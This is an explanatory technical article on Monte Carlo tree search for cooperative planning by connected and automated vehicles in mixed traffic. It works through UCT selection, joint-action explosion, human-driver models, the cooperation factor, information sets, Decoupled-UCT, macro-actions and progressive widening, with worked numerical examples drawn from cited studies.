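# Monte Carlo Tree Search for Cooperative Driving by Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic

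## The problem and the basic search method

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a way of choosing an action by simulating many possible futures and focusing most of the simulations on the promising ones. It became famous through board games, especially Go. Since about 2016, researchers have also used it to plan the movements of self-driving vehicles, including groups that coordinate with one another on roads shared with human drivers.

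*A Value Based Parallel Update MCTS Method for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision Making* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated scene that shows why coordination can matter. Six vehicles, two of them self-driving, travel in the same direction on a three-lane road. One of the self-driving vehicles needs to reach an exit but can neither speed up nor change lanes, because one human-driven car is about 9 metres ahead in its lane and another is almost level with it in the next lane. The second self-driving vehicle is also in that next lane, about 10 metres ahead of the human-driven car there. If it considers only its own progress, it will hold its speed or accelerate, and the first vehicle will stay trapped. By braking, it could make the human driver behind it brake too, which would open a gap.

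A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) is a self-driving vehicle that exchanges data with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. This wireless exchange is called vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. The planner can observe and predict a human-driven vehicle (HDV) but cannot control it. Mixed traffic contains both CAVs and HDVs, and the penetration rate is the share of vehicles that are CAVs, which is one third in the scene above.

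Many connected vehicles are already on public roads, where they mostly pass on information. About 2.5 million vehicles in Europe carry V2X equipment, according to Böhm's *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025). The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States’ 2025 ITS reports* (2026) reports about 5,900 roadside units. V2X services now cover 32,700 km of the EU's trunk network, 12,000 km of that through mobile networks alone. These services help people drive with more foresight, for instance by warning of hazards, but do not plan manoeuvres. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) has a $60 million V2X programme at three sites. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) reports that two of the sites held their readiness demonstrations in July and August 2026, with features such as red-light warnings and signal priority for emergency vehicles. The same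 notice invites proposals for cooperative driving automation prototypes, with up to $5 million available in total.

Driverless fleets are further along. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was carrying riders in 14 cities by September. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A driverless car is a CAV only if it also exchanges data with the vehicles or equipment around it, so none of these figures is a CAV penetration rate.

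### Cooperative driving as a Markov game

Han and colleagues state the planning problem as a multi-agent Markov game. This is a standard model of several decision-makers in a shared world, where the next state depends only on the present state and on what everyone does now. It has these parts:

- The agents are the N CAVs. HDVs are not agents.
- The state s records the position, speed and lane of every vehicle, HDVs included. A separate probability distribution describes where the vehicles start.
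- The joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) holds one action for each CAV, all taken at the same moment.
- The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the CAVs take joint action a in state s.
- The reward rᵢ scores each agent's step, with credit for speed and for reaching its destination and a heavy penalty for a collision.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

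The planner looks for the behaviour that maximizes the expected discounted total over all agents and all time steps:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ rᵢ(t) ]

The inner sum makes the problem cooperative. A CAV that brakes for another gives up some of its own reward, but the total reward still rises if the other vehicle gains more. The discount is mild in practice. Han and colleagues set γ to 0.99 with a time step of 0.1 seconds, so a reward five seconds away keeps about 61% of its weight.

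The transition probabilities P model how human drivers respond. Suppose a CAV brakes in front of an HDV, whose driver will slow down with probability 0.8 and change lanes with probability 0.2. The same joint action can then lead to two different next states, with those probabilities. The planner cannot choose between them, so it can only favor joint actions that are likely to lead to good human responses. This limits cooperation in mixed traffic, because a gap that depends on an HDV is never certain to open.

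Cooperative driving can also be planned with optimization, game theory or multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Optimization computes trajectories or a merging order by solving a mathematical program. It can guarantee the best solution for the model but is often too slow for large problems. Game theory treats each vehicle as a player with its own interests and looks for an equilibrium, which may be hard to compute and may not be best for the group. MARL trains the vehicles' policies beforehand by trial and error, but training takes a long time and the policies are hard to prove safe. MCTS runs when a decision is needed, starting from the current traffic.

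### One pass of the search

The search builds a tree whose root is the current traffic state. Each branch is a joint action, and each node below the root is a state that could follow. The tree starts with only the root, and the search expands it by repeating a sequence of four steps.

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the algorithm follows branches downward, choosing at every node by a fixed rule, until it comes to the edge of the tree.
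2. Expansion. There it adds one or more new nodes for actions that it has not yet tried. Impossible actions, such as a right lane change from the rightmost lane, drop out at this point.
3. Rollout. From the new node it simulates traffic forward until the planning horizon, or until something such as a collision ends the simulation. The vehicles follow some simple default behaviour in the meantime.
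4. Backpropagation. It scores the simulated future and updates the average score and the visit count of every node on the path back to the root.

The designer chooses how vehicles behave by default in the rollout. *Tactical Cooperative Planning for Autonomous Highway Driving using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lenz, Kessler and Knoll, 2016) has every vehicle follow a standard car-following formula. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner, 2018) has the simulated vehicles take random actions. Random driving takes little compute and needs no expertise, but it produces many futures that no sensible driver would cause.

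Most of the intelligence of the method sits in the selection rule. The standard one is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each node it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · √( ln N / n(a) )

Here Q(a) is the average score of the rollouts that went through action a, n(a) is the number of those rollouts, N is the number of visits to the node, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have scored well so far. The second is a bonus for actions with few trials, whose averages are still unreliable. This bonus shrinks as n(a) grows and rises slowly while the search tries other actions, so no action is permanently abandoned.

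Take a node with 20 visits, scores between 0 and 1, and c = 1. To keep the example small, only three joint actions are available to the boxed-in CAV and its helper:

| Joint action | Average score Q | Visits n | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold their speed | 0.60 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Helper brakes, boxed-in CAV holds its speed | 0.55 | 5 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Both accelerate | 0.30 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

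UCT selects the joint action in which the helper brakes, although holding speed has the higher average. Suppose the new rollout scores only 0.25. Backpropagation lowers the average for braking from 0.55 to 0.50 and raises its visit count to 6, so its total falls to 1.21. The next pass then selects "both accelerate", whose total is now 1.31.

The constant c strongly affects which action the search tries next. In the original table, the search would have kept holding speed with c = 0.1, but switched to accelerating, the action with the worst record, with c = 1.41. A sensible value also depends on the scale of the scores, which is why Lenz and colleagues rescale theirs to lie between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues use c = 21 with rewards in the tens. They also change the bonus to c · p(a) · √( ln N / (1 + n(a)) ), where p(a) is a prior guess at how promising the action is. Under plain UCT, an untried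 action has an infinite bonus, so every action gets one trial before any gets a second. Adding 1 to the visit count makes the bonus finite, so the search no longer has to try every action first.

When the search budget runs out, the planner executes the best action at the root. Han and colleagues choose the action with the highest average score. One time step later, the search starts again from the vehicles' new positions, and it can reuse the part of the old tree below the chosen action. The planner can also stop the search at any moment and still get an answer. Lenz and colleagues list this first among their reasons for using MCTS in a vehicle, though they note that the answer might not be optimal. Under certain conditions, more rollouts bring the averages closer to the true values, but a moving car may not have time to meet those conditions.

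### How the joint actions multiply

In a board game the players move in turn and each move is a single choice. Coordinated vehicles all act at once, and the number of combinations is the product of their individual options. Han and colleagues give each CAV nine actions: accelerate, hold speed or brake, each combined with a left lane change, no lane change or a right lane change. Kurzer and colleagues use five, because in their set a vehicle cannot change speed and lane in the same action. The choice looks harmless for one vehicle, less so for eight:

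| Number of CAVs | Joint actions, 9 per vehicle | Joint actions, 5 per vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 81 | 25 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 625 |
| 8 | 43,046,721 | 390,625 |

These are the options for a single time step. At 0.1 seconds per step, one second of driving takes ten steps, over which two CAVs with nine actions each have 81¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a million sequences per second would need about 385,000 years to check them all.

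MCTS does not enumerate the sequences, which is its main advantage over exhaustive search. It does need to sample the first level of the tree well enough to tell good joint actions from bad ones. Han and colleagues allow 200 rollouts per decision. For two CAVs, that is between two and three per joint action if spread evenly, which is few but workable because UCT soon concentrates the rollouts on the more promising actions. For four CAVs, 200 rollouts would leave about 97% of the joint actions untried. Discarding illegal moves helps only a little, because a vehicle in an outer lane still has six of its nine actions, so two such vehicles have 36 joint actions.

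Faster hardware does not make the method workable either, because each additional CAV multiplies the work by nine. Planners for more than two or three vehicles therefore need to avoid treating every joint action as a separate case. They can search over fewer and longer actions, choose each vehicle's action in turn, or use the result of one bad rollout to evaluate similar actions.

### Central and per-vehicle planning

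The size of the problem also depends on who does the planning. Han and colleagues use a central coordinator, a single computer responsible for a stretch of road. It receives the position, speed and destination of every CAV there, searches over their joint actions and sends each vehicle an instruction, which the vehicle always follows. This arrangement suits manoeuvres in which one CAV makes room for another at its own expense, because the same computer controls both and can ensure that the second uses the gap. But the coordinator has to plan over the full joint action space, and it depends on the radio link. Han and colleagues assume error-free communication and acknowledge that delays and lost messages could break that assumption on a real road.

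In per-vehicle planning, each automated vehicle runs its own search and executes only its own part of the result. Lenz and colleagues and Kurzer and colleagues both do this without any communication. In the 2016 planner, the tree also contains decisions for nearby vehicles, on the assumption that each tries to lower its own costs. An HDV's actions may therefore appear as branches in such a tree, but they are predictions, not commands sent to the driver. Vehicles farther away follow a traffic model.

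Planning separately also allows the search to store fewer values. Kurzer and colleagues store a value for each action of each vehicle, averaged over whatever the others did at the same time. With eight vehicles and nine actions, that means 72 averages per node, whereas a table of joint actions would need 43 million entries. However, a lane change that is excellent when the neighbour brakes and disastrous when it does not will have a mediocre average, so the search may need many rollouts before it settles on the lane change and the braking together. Separate planning also adds a risk on the road, because two CAVs can each predict that the other will give way.

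### Predicting the human drivers

Every rollout has to move the HDVs forward, so the search needs a model of how people drive. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which computes a driver's acceleration from the vehicle's own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the vehicle in front. Lenz and colleagues use it in this form:

acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d / s)² ]

d = s₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

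In the first line, v is the current speed, v₀ is the driver's desired speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and d is the desired gap. The maximum acceleration is a, and the exponent δ controls how early the driver eases off when approaching v₀. In the second line, the desired gap consists of a minimum distance s₀, a distance that grows with speed according to the time gap T, and an extra margin when the driver is approaching the vehicle ahead at relative speed Δv. The driver's comfortable braking deceleration is b.

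Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 m/s, wants to travel at 30 m/s, and is 40 metres behind the next car. Let a and b both be 2 m/s², T 1.5 seconds, s₀ 2 metres and δ 4. If the car ahead is also travelling at 20 m/s, the wanted gap is 32 metres. The actual gap is larger, and the driver accelerates gently, at about 0.3 m/s². If the car ahead slows to 15 m/s, the wanted gap grows to 57 metres and the driver brakes at about 2.5 m/s². A cooperating CAV can exploit this reaction when it slows down to make room for another vehicle.

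The formula is deterministic and does not cover lane changes. Han and colleagues use a related formula, the Krauss model, which limits each driver's speed so that they can still stop in time, then subtracts a random amount to represent human imperfection. Because of this random term, the same joint action can lead to different traffic in different rollouts, as the transition function requires. Separate rules determine when the simulated drivers change lanes.

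Both models are crude, but planners use them because they are fast. Suppose that a decision takes 200 rollouts, that each covers five seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, and that four HDVs are present. The planner then evaluates the driver model 40,000 times. At one microsecond per evaluation, this takes 0.04 seconds, which fits between two decisions a tenth of a second apart. A more realistic model that needed one millisecond per evaluation would take 40 seconds, and the vehicle would be well past its exit by then. Running rollouts in parallel reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. Lenz and colleagues note that a model learned from real driving data could replace the IDM. With a fixed time limit, the accuracy gained from such a model would have to make up for the smaller number of rollouts.

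A cooperative plan depends on accurate predictions of how other drivers will behave. In the boxed-in scene, the gap opens because the simulated driver behind the helper is cautious and brakes. All the HDVs in that simulation and in the planner's rollouts follow the same rules, so the prediction is right apart from the random term. A real driver might change lanes, or close the gap to keep the other car out. The helper would then have slowed down for nothing, and more rollouts with the same driver model would not have revealed this danger.

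## Highway merging without communication (Lenz, Kessler and Knoll, 2016)

The 2016 planner by Lenz and colleagues is an early adaptation of MCTS to cooperative driving. Kurzer and colleagues credit it with first showing the method's potential in this area. Their own 2018 planner kept the cooperation factor from Lenz's planner but replaced its handling of simultaneous decisions with separate value estimates for each vehicle.

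Lenz and colleagues did not expect many cars to carry radios soon, so their planner controls one car and has to predict its neighbours' choices. Planners that predict other cars only from their past motion have trouble in dense traffic. If no gap is open now, such a planner predicts that none will open and plans to stop at the end of the lane. Human drivers in that position usually start to merge and expect someone to make room.

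### Which vehicles make decisions

The planner ignores vehicles beyond a certain distance and treats the rest in three ways:

- The ego vehicle is the car that the planner controls.
- Interacting vehicles can directly change the ego vehicle's costs, and it can directly change theirs. They choose their own actions in the search tree.
- Merely influenced vehicles have a one-way connection with the ego vehicle. A car farther back may have to brake when the ego vehicle brakes, for instance, without affecting it in return. These vehicles always follow the IDM, but their costs still count in the ego vehicle's plan.

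Each deciding vehicle has up to seven actions. It can hold its speed, speed up or slow down at a fixed rate, keep a constant time gap to the car ahead, stop at a given point, or change lane to the left or right. Gap keeping is possible only behind another car and uses the IDM formula directly. Stopping uses the same formula but treats the end of the lane as a stationary car ahead.

Limiting how many vehicles make decisions keeps the tree manageable. If all eight vehicles in the paper's example scene chose freely among seven actions, there would be about 5.8 million joint actions, whereas three deciding vehicles have 343. Kurzer and colleagues report that each action in the planner also lasts one second and that a plan may include only one lane change.

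The IDM controls every vehicle in the rollouts, so none of them makes room in advance for a car alongside. Only decisions in the tree can produce this behavior.

### Simultaneous decisions in a sequential tree

All the vehicles decide at the same moment, but each node of an ordinary search tree holds one player's choice. Lenz and colleagues therefore let the vehicles choose one after another, and advance the simulated traffic only after the last one has chosen. This order exists only in the search, but it gives later vehicles an unfair advantage. The second vehicle's node lies below a particular choice by the first, so the search can find a different reply to each choice. On the road, the second driver would have to decide without knowing what the first was about to do.

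*Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) describes the resulting distortion in games between opponents. The first player is too pessimistic because its opponent seems able to see and counter its move. The second is too optimistic because it treats the first player's move as already fixed. With cooperating cars, the error is instead to assume that they will always coordinate perfectly.

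Suppose a merging car can go ahead of a car in the left lane or drop behind it, while the left-lane car can brake or accelerate. These invented costs are the totals for both cars:

| | Left-lane car brakes | Left-lane car accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging car goes ahead | 10 | 100 |
| Merging car drops behind | 60 | 20 |

If the left-lane car could see the other car's choice, it would brake in the first row and accelerate in the second. The search would then estimate a cost of 10 for going ahead and 20 for dropping behind. The dangerous mismatch, with a cost of 100, would have almost no effect on these estimates.

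The remedy is the information set, a group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart. Here it contains all the nodes at which the left-lane car makes its decision, whatever the merging car has chosen. These nodes share one visit count and one average score for each action, which forces the left-lane car to follow the same strategy in all of them. Suppose the merging car has gone ahead in half of the rollouts, and the left-lane car has tried both actions equally often against each choice. Braking then has an average cost of 35 and accelerating 60, so the left-lane car favours braking. The merging car does best to go ahead, and the search settles on the combination with the lowest cost. Once the simulation has carried out both actions, the cars can see them and respond in the next round.

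However, shared statistics do not guarantee a good joint decision. If the merging car had dropped behind in three quarters of the early rollouts, braking would have an average cost of 47.5 and accelerating 40. The left-lane car would then favour accelerating, which would make dropping behind the better choice for the merging car, and the search could stay with a combination whose cost is 20 instead of 10 for a long time. The bonus for rarely tried actions may correct this if the search budget is large enough.

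Cowling and colleagues used a different selection rule for simultaneous moves that can keep the choice random. This makes sense in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. Lenz and colleagues kept the standard UCT rule, which tends towards a single action, and predictability is useful when two cars merge. Programs for games with hidden information still commonly search over information sets, according to *MAPLE* (2026).

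### The cooperation factor

The planner gives each vehicle i a cost Jᵢ, a weighted sum of several terms. The vehicle pays for changing lane, for deviating from its desired speed, for accelerating or braking, and for being close to obstacles or other vehicles. A collision or other invalid state costs far more. The search then evaluates each vehicle's choices by a cooperative cost:

J_i,coop = Jᵢ + λ Σ Jⱼ

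The sum covers all the other vehicles j. With λ = 0, a vehicle considers only its own cost. With λ = 1, it gives the others' costs the same weight as its own and so tries to minimize the total. With λ = 0.5, it will accept one unit of extra cost if this reduces the others' total cost by more than two units.

Lenz and colleagues tested the effect of λ with two cars travelling at the same speed on a two-lane road. The right lane ends, so the car in it has to merge left.

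| λ | What the cars do | Merging car's cost | Left-lane car's cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Left-lane car holds its speed; merging car brakes hard | 141.7 | 0 | 141.7 |
| 0.5 | Left-lane car speeds up slightly; merging car slows and merges behind it | 90.6 | 25.7 | 116.3 |
| 1 | Left-lane car brakes gently; merging car merges ahead of it | 10.1 | 62.2 | 72.3 |

The paper gives the last total as 73.3, although its parts sum to 72.3. With either figure, full cooperation roughly halves the total cost. It raises the left-lane car's cost from 0 to 62.2 and lowers the merging car's by 131.6.

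The published costs also allow a check on the planner. Applying the formula to the left-lane car gives its cooperative cost for each of the three outcomes:

| Left-lane car's action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds its speed | 0 | 70.9 | 141.7 |
| Speeds up slightly | 25.7 | 71.0 | 116.3 |
| Brakes gently | 62.2 | 67.3 | 72.3 |

At λ = 0.5, braking has the lowest cost of the three for the left-lane car, and it is also the best of the three for the merging car. Yet the left-lane car sped up in the experiment, even though speeding up is not its lowest-cost option at any value of λ. Lenz and colleagues do not discuss this. One possible reason is that the planner looks only a limited distance ahead, while the published costs may cover the whole manoeuvre. The search may also have chosen a compatible but inferior pair of actions, as in the invented example. The middle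 row of the experiment is therefore weak evidence that a moderate λ produces a moderate compromise.

### Larger merging tests

Lenz and colleagues set λ to 1 for two larger simulations. One has four vehicles on a two-lane road. The ego vehicle is already in the continuing lane, and another car has to merge into steady traffic. The gap is too small at first, so the ego vehicle slows down to let the other car in. This makes the vehicles behind it brake too, and the spacing gradually evens out again.

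In the other simulation, three vehicles interact in congested traffic on three lanes. The ego vehicle has to merge and needs a car in the middle lane to move over. The ego vehicle keeps its speed for the first second instead of braking, because the search predicts that this car may change lanes. The car does so, and the ego vehicle merges.

The planner found these cooperative manoeuvres by searching over actions and costs, without rules that prescribed them, which was an interesting result in 2016. But each test is a single illustrated scene, without a success rate or a comparison with another planner. Lenz and colleagues also give no computing times, numbers of rollouts, time step or planning horizon, so the paper contains no evidence that the planner was fast enough for a real car.

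### When another driver does not yield

In all these simulations, the other vehicles behave as the planner expects. The planner assumes that they have the same kind of cost function as the ego vehicle and choose λ in the same way. Two CAVs from the same manufacturer might satisfy this assumption, but a human driver's costs are unknown, and without communication the planner cannot distinguish automated cars from human-driven ones.

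In the two-car merge with λ = 1, the planner assigns the left-lane driver a cost of 72.3 for braking and 141.7 for holding speed, so it predicts that the driver will brake. A driver who cares only about their own journey would hold their speed, because their own cost is 62.2 for braking and 0 for holding speed.

Lenz and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers' costs are unclear and their decisions often not optimal. They found their plans robust to such variations and give two reasons. If two actions seem about equally costly to another driver, the search tries both about equally often, and the plan reflects the average result. The finished tree also contains replies to unexpected actions. They call this a strong indication of robustness, though not a proof.

 

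These reasons offer little protection against a driver who refuses to yield. With λ = 1, refusing appears to have a high cost, so the search rarely tries it. Suppose going ahead has a cost of 10 for the merging car if the other driver yields and 200 if not, while braking early has a cost of 60. If the driver refuses in 5% of the rollouts, going ahead has an average cost of 19.5 and appears better than braking. If 40% of real drivers refuse, its true average cost is 86. The tree may well contain a response to the refusal, but that response would be based on few rollouts.

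Replanning can partly compensate for this. Kurzer and colleagues tested their planner at a bottleneck where a parked vehicle blocked the lane of the planner's car. An oncoming car drove at a constant speed, set between 5 and 17 m/s, and never reacted to the planner's car. By replanning at every step, the planner's car went first when the oncoming car was slow and waited when it was fast. However, the planner's car started 95 metres from the obstacle at only 10 m/s, so it had plenty of room to stop.

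A merging car may have little room to wait for a gap. At 15 m/s with 60 metres of lane left, it can stop by braking at 1.9 m/s². If it waits one second, it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and after three seconds at 7.5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Replanning updates the cars' positions but not λ, so the new search may again predict that the same driver will yield, unless the cost of yielding has become too high.

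Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, measured what a wrong assumption costs an MCTS planner. Their simulated car had to merge into slow traffic with some gaps below two metres. Each driver had a cooperation level between 0 (ignores the merging car) and 1 (yields if the merging car will arrive first). This level governs when a driver yields and is not the same quantity as λ. The planner had half a second per decision, and the team ran 1,000 scenarios for each assumption:

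- Assuming that everyone yields gave the fastest merges.
- Assuming that nobody yields gave the slowest merges and the most failures to finish within 50 seconds.
- Assuming a level of 0.5 for everyone gave results in between.

All three assumptions led to collisions in far more than 1% of the scenarios. When the planner was given each driver's true level, it had no collisions but still often ran out of time.

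A real planner has to infer such traits from behaviour. For a learned driving policy, Bouton and colleagues do this by predicting each driver's next position and speed under two hypotheses, "yields" and "does not yield", and comparing both predictions with what the driver does. For example, the two predicted speeds might differ by 1 m/s, with an assumed error of 1 m/s. If the driver exactly matches the "does not yield" prediction, a 50% belief that the driver will yield falls to 38% after one half-second step and to 12% after four, judging by speed alone.

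Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested this kind of inference within MCTS. Their simulated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre, among drivers ranging from timid to aggressive. A planner that assumed drivers were normal usually reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations, such as hard braking. Compared with simpler planners, the best inference method typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. Performance dropped when the planner allowed for too narrow a range of drivers, but suffered little when the range was too wide.

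These simulated drivers still follow formulas. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people resolve merging conflicts. The drivers held a constant acceleration until something prompted a new decision, rather than adjusting continuously to minimize a cost. Starting positions and speeds mostly determined who went first, and the outcome was close to even only when neither driver had an advantage. A driver's character may therefore matter less than λ suggests, except in close cases. But neither driver had right of way, unlike at a real lane ending.

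People may also treat an automated car differently. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had 20 drivers merge in virtual reality with a car whose controller predicts human reactions, though not by MCTS. About 3% of the trials with the automated car ended in a collision, compared with 1% between humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drivers spent longer watching the automated car and generally felt less safe around it. Thirteen noticed that some cars behaved differently, although nobody had told them that any were automated. Seven of them responded more cautiously, while five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, so a single value of λ cannot describe both responses.

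Later work often estimates each driver's social value orientation, which measures how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own. It plays much the same role as λ but is still difficult to estimate in real time, according to the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025). In a simulation in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a driver speeds up to keep an automated car out. The automated car revises its estimate of that driver and merges ahead of a more conservative one farther back. In another run, all the drivers are aggressive, and the automated car has to slow down repeatedly before it can merge.

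## Macro-actions and continuous manoeuvres without communication (Kurzer and colleagues, from 2018)

The 2016 planner's one-second actions and limit of one lane change per plan are enough for a highway merge but not for overtaking, which takes at least two lane changes and often more than ten seconds. Its small set of actions is also too coarse for a street where two cars can pass each other between parked vehicles only if one moves half a metre to the side. A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has worked on both problems since 2018, again for vehicles that do not communicate. Kurzer and colleagues first made the actions longer. Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner (2018) then replaced the fixed set of actions with a continuous range of manoeuvres in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Both of the group's planners use the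 cooperation factor λ and keep separate values for each vehicle's actions, a method called Decoupled-UCT.

### Separate values for each vehicle

Under Decoupled-UCT, all the vehicles at a node choose at the same moment, each by applying the UCT rule to its own actions. The search then follows the branch for the resulting joint action. The tree still has a separate branch for every joint action that the search has tried, but the averages that guide the choices belong to single vehicles. For vehicle i, the value of action aⁱ in state s is

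Q(s, aⁱ) = [ Σ N(s, a) · Q(s, a) ] / N(s, aⁱ)

The sum covers all joint actions a in which vehicle i takes action aⁱ. N(s, a) is the number of rollouts through such a joint action, Q(s, a) is their average score, and N(s, aⁱ) is the number of rollouts in which vehicle i took aⁱ, whatever the others did. This step is called marginalization. In practice, the search keeps a running average for each aⁱ, which gives the same number without storing any Q(s, a).

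Kurzer's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Cooperative Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2023), uses the example of two vehicles with three actions each. A table of their joint actions needs nine values, while Decoupled-UCT needs six, three for each vehicle. To get started, a joint search has to try all nine combinations once, whereas Decoupled-UCT needs only three rollouts if neither vehicle repeats an action. The other six combinations enter the tree only if the search picks them later.

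The method runs into trouble when an action is good only in combination with another vehicle's action. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap between parked vehicles. Each can move to the edge of the road, hold its line or brake, and they can pass at full speed only if both move over. These invented scores apply to both cars:

| | Car B moves over | Car B holds its line | Car B brakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
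| Car A moves over | 10 | −20 | 3 |
| Car A holds its line | −20 | −20 | 5 |
| Car A brakes | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If the search has tried all nine combinations equally often, moving over averages −2.3, holding the line −11.7 and braking 4. Both cars therefore brake and score 4, although 10 was possible. More rollouts do not necessarily help. If each car now brakes in 80% of the rollouts and divides the rest evenly between the other two actions, moving over averages 1.4 and braking still averages 4. A table of joint actions would have recorded the 10 after a single visit to that combination. The information sets in the 2016 planner share this weakness.

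In the macro-action planner, Kurzer and colleagues have each vehicle ignore the UCT values with a small probability ε and pick any of its actions at random, partly because plain UCT may not settle on an equilibrium when players move simultaneously. This occasionally produces the good combination, in which both cars move over. With ε = 0.1 and two cars that otherwise brake, that would happen in about one rollout in 900.

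### Manoeuvres that last several steps

A macro-action is a manoeuvre that covers several time steps. With five basic actions (accelerate, decelerate, do nothing, and change lane to the left or right), a single vehicle looking 20 steps ahead has about 95 trillion possible sequences. Macro-actions give this search some structure. The planner has four of them:

| Macro-action | Can start when | Ends when |
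| --- | --- | --- |
| Overtake | the vehicle is behind a slower one and has a lane to its left | it is ahead of the slower vehicle |
| Merge in | it is not in its desired lane | it is in its desired lane |
| Make room | always | at any time |
| Reach desired velocity | it is not at its desired speed | it is at its desired speed |

The designer supplies only these conditions and a list of the basic actions that each macro-action may use. The search has to find out how to overtake as well as whether to. It does this on two levels. On the upper level a vehicle chooses a macro-action, and on the lower level it chooses basic actions until the macro-action ends. Both levels have their own averages, which the same rollouts update. The value of a macro-action ω that lasts τ steps is the expected value of

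r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_τ + γ^τ · V(s′)

The terms with r are the rewards during the macro-action, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from the state in which it ends. The lower level counts only the rewards during the macro-action. Suppose an overtake lasts three steps and the rollout continues for a fourth. The value of the decision to overtake includes all four rewards, but the value of a left lane change within the overtake includes only the first three. What happens after the overtake therefore does not affect the choice of steps within it.

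Vehicles finish their macro-actions at different times. One car may need eight steps to overtake, while another needs only two to make room. Kurzer and colleagues let each vehicle choose a new macro-action as soon as its current one ends. The planner could also leave the second car idle until the first has finished, or interrupt the overtake when the second car is done, but both options require all vehicles to decide at the same time, which only a central planner can arrange. Vehicles can choose at different times because only basic actions move the simulated traffic, and each vehicle contributes one at every step, whether it is starting a manoeuvre or is halfway through.

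When a vehicle replans after each step, it does not store the macro-action it was following, so it can abandon an overtake that no longer makes sense.

A random rollout may never reach a vehicle's desired lane or speed, so the planner also rewards progress towards them. This technique, called potential-based reward shaping, adds γ·φ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each step, where the potential φ is higher the closer a vehicle is to its desired speed and lane. Suppose γ is 1 and φ is minus the absolute difference between a car's speed and its desired speed. A car with a desired speed of 25 m/s gains 2 points by accelerating from 15 to 17 m/s and loses them if it slows back down, so it cannot collect points by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down. Over a whole plan, the intermediate potentials cancel out, leaving only those at the start and the end. The start is the same for every plan, and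 the potential at the end serves as a rough estimate of the rewards beyond the planning horizon. In theory, this shaping speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

### Tests of the macro-action planner

In the first test, three cars drive in the same lane at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart. Their desired speeds are 25 m/s for the rear car, 20 for the middle one and 15 for the front one. Each runs its own search with λ = 1 and 2,000 iterations, each a pass through the four steps of the search. A time step lasts two seconds, so the maximum of 20 steps covers 40 seconds. The rear car planned to move two lanes to the left, accelerate past both of the others and return. The middle car overtook using only the adjacent lane, and the front car made room. The same macro-action thus produced two different manoeuvres, as intended, though this was illustrated in only one run.

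The second test compares the planner with an ordinary search over basic actions. Two cars travel at 25 m/s on a three-lane road where four parked vehicles block the outer lanes. Each result is the average of 30 runs. The ordinary search collected more reward with few iterations, but the macro-action planner did better above about 100 iterations and reached a higher final reward. Some built-in knowledge of how to overtake made the macro-action planner learn faster without changing its final reward.

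Looking further ahead made the ordinary search worse. Its rollouts are random, so longer ones are more likely to end in a collision. If each step had a 10% chance of a collision, 59% of five-step rollouts would avoid one, but only 12% of 20-step rollouts would. Almost every action then looks bad, and the car brakes to a standstill as the safest option. The result supports macro-actions for long horizons, but the ordinary search is a weak baseline, because better rollouts might have fixed the same problem. Kurzer and colleagues report only rewards for this test, not success or collision rates.

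### Choosing from a continuous range

In the continuous planner, an action specifies how much the vehicle's speed and lateral position should change by the end of the action. The planner connects the start and end states with fifth-degree polynomials, which make the ride smooth by minimizing jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It then checks whether a car could physically follow the path, and penalizes paths that are undrivable, leave the road or cause a collision.

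Because UCT tries every action once before repeating any, it would keep sampling new ones from a continuous range and never learn much about any of them. Progressive widening solves this by starting with a few actions and adding more as the visits to a state accumulate. The permitted number of actions is

|A(s)| = ⌊ c · N(s)^α ⌋

where N(s) is the number of visits, c and α are constants set by experiment, and the brackets mean rounding down. With c = 2 and α = 0.5, a state has 20 actions after 100 visits and 63 after 1,000. The average number of visits per action thus rises from 5 to about 16, so the estimates improve even as the choice widens.

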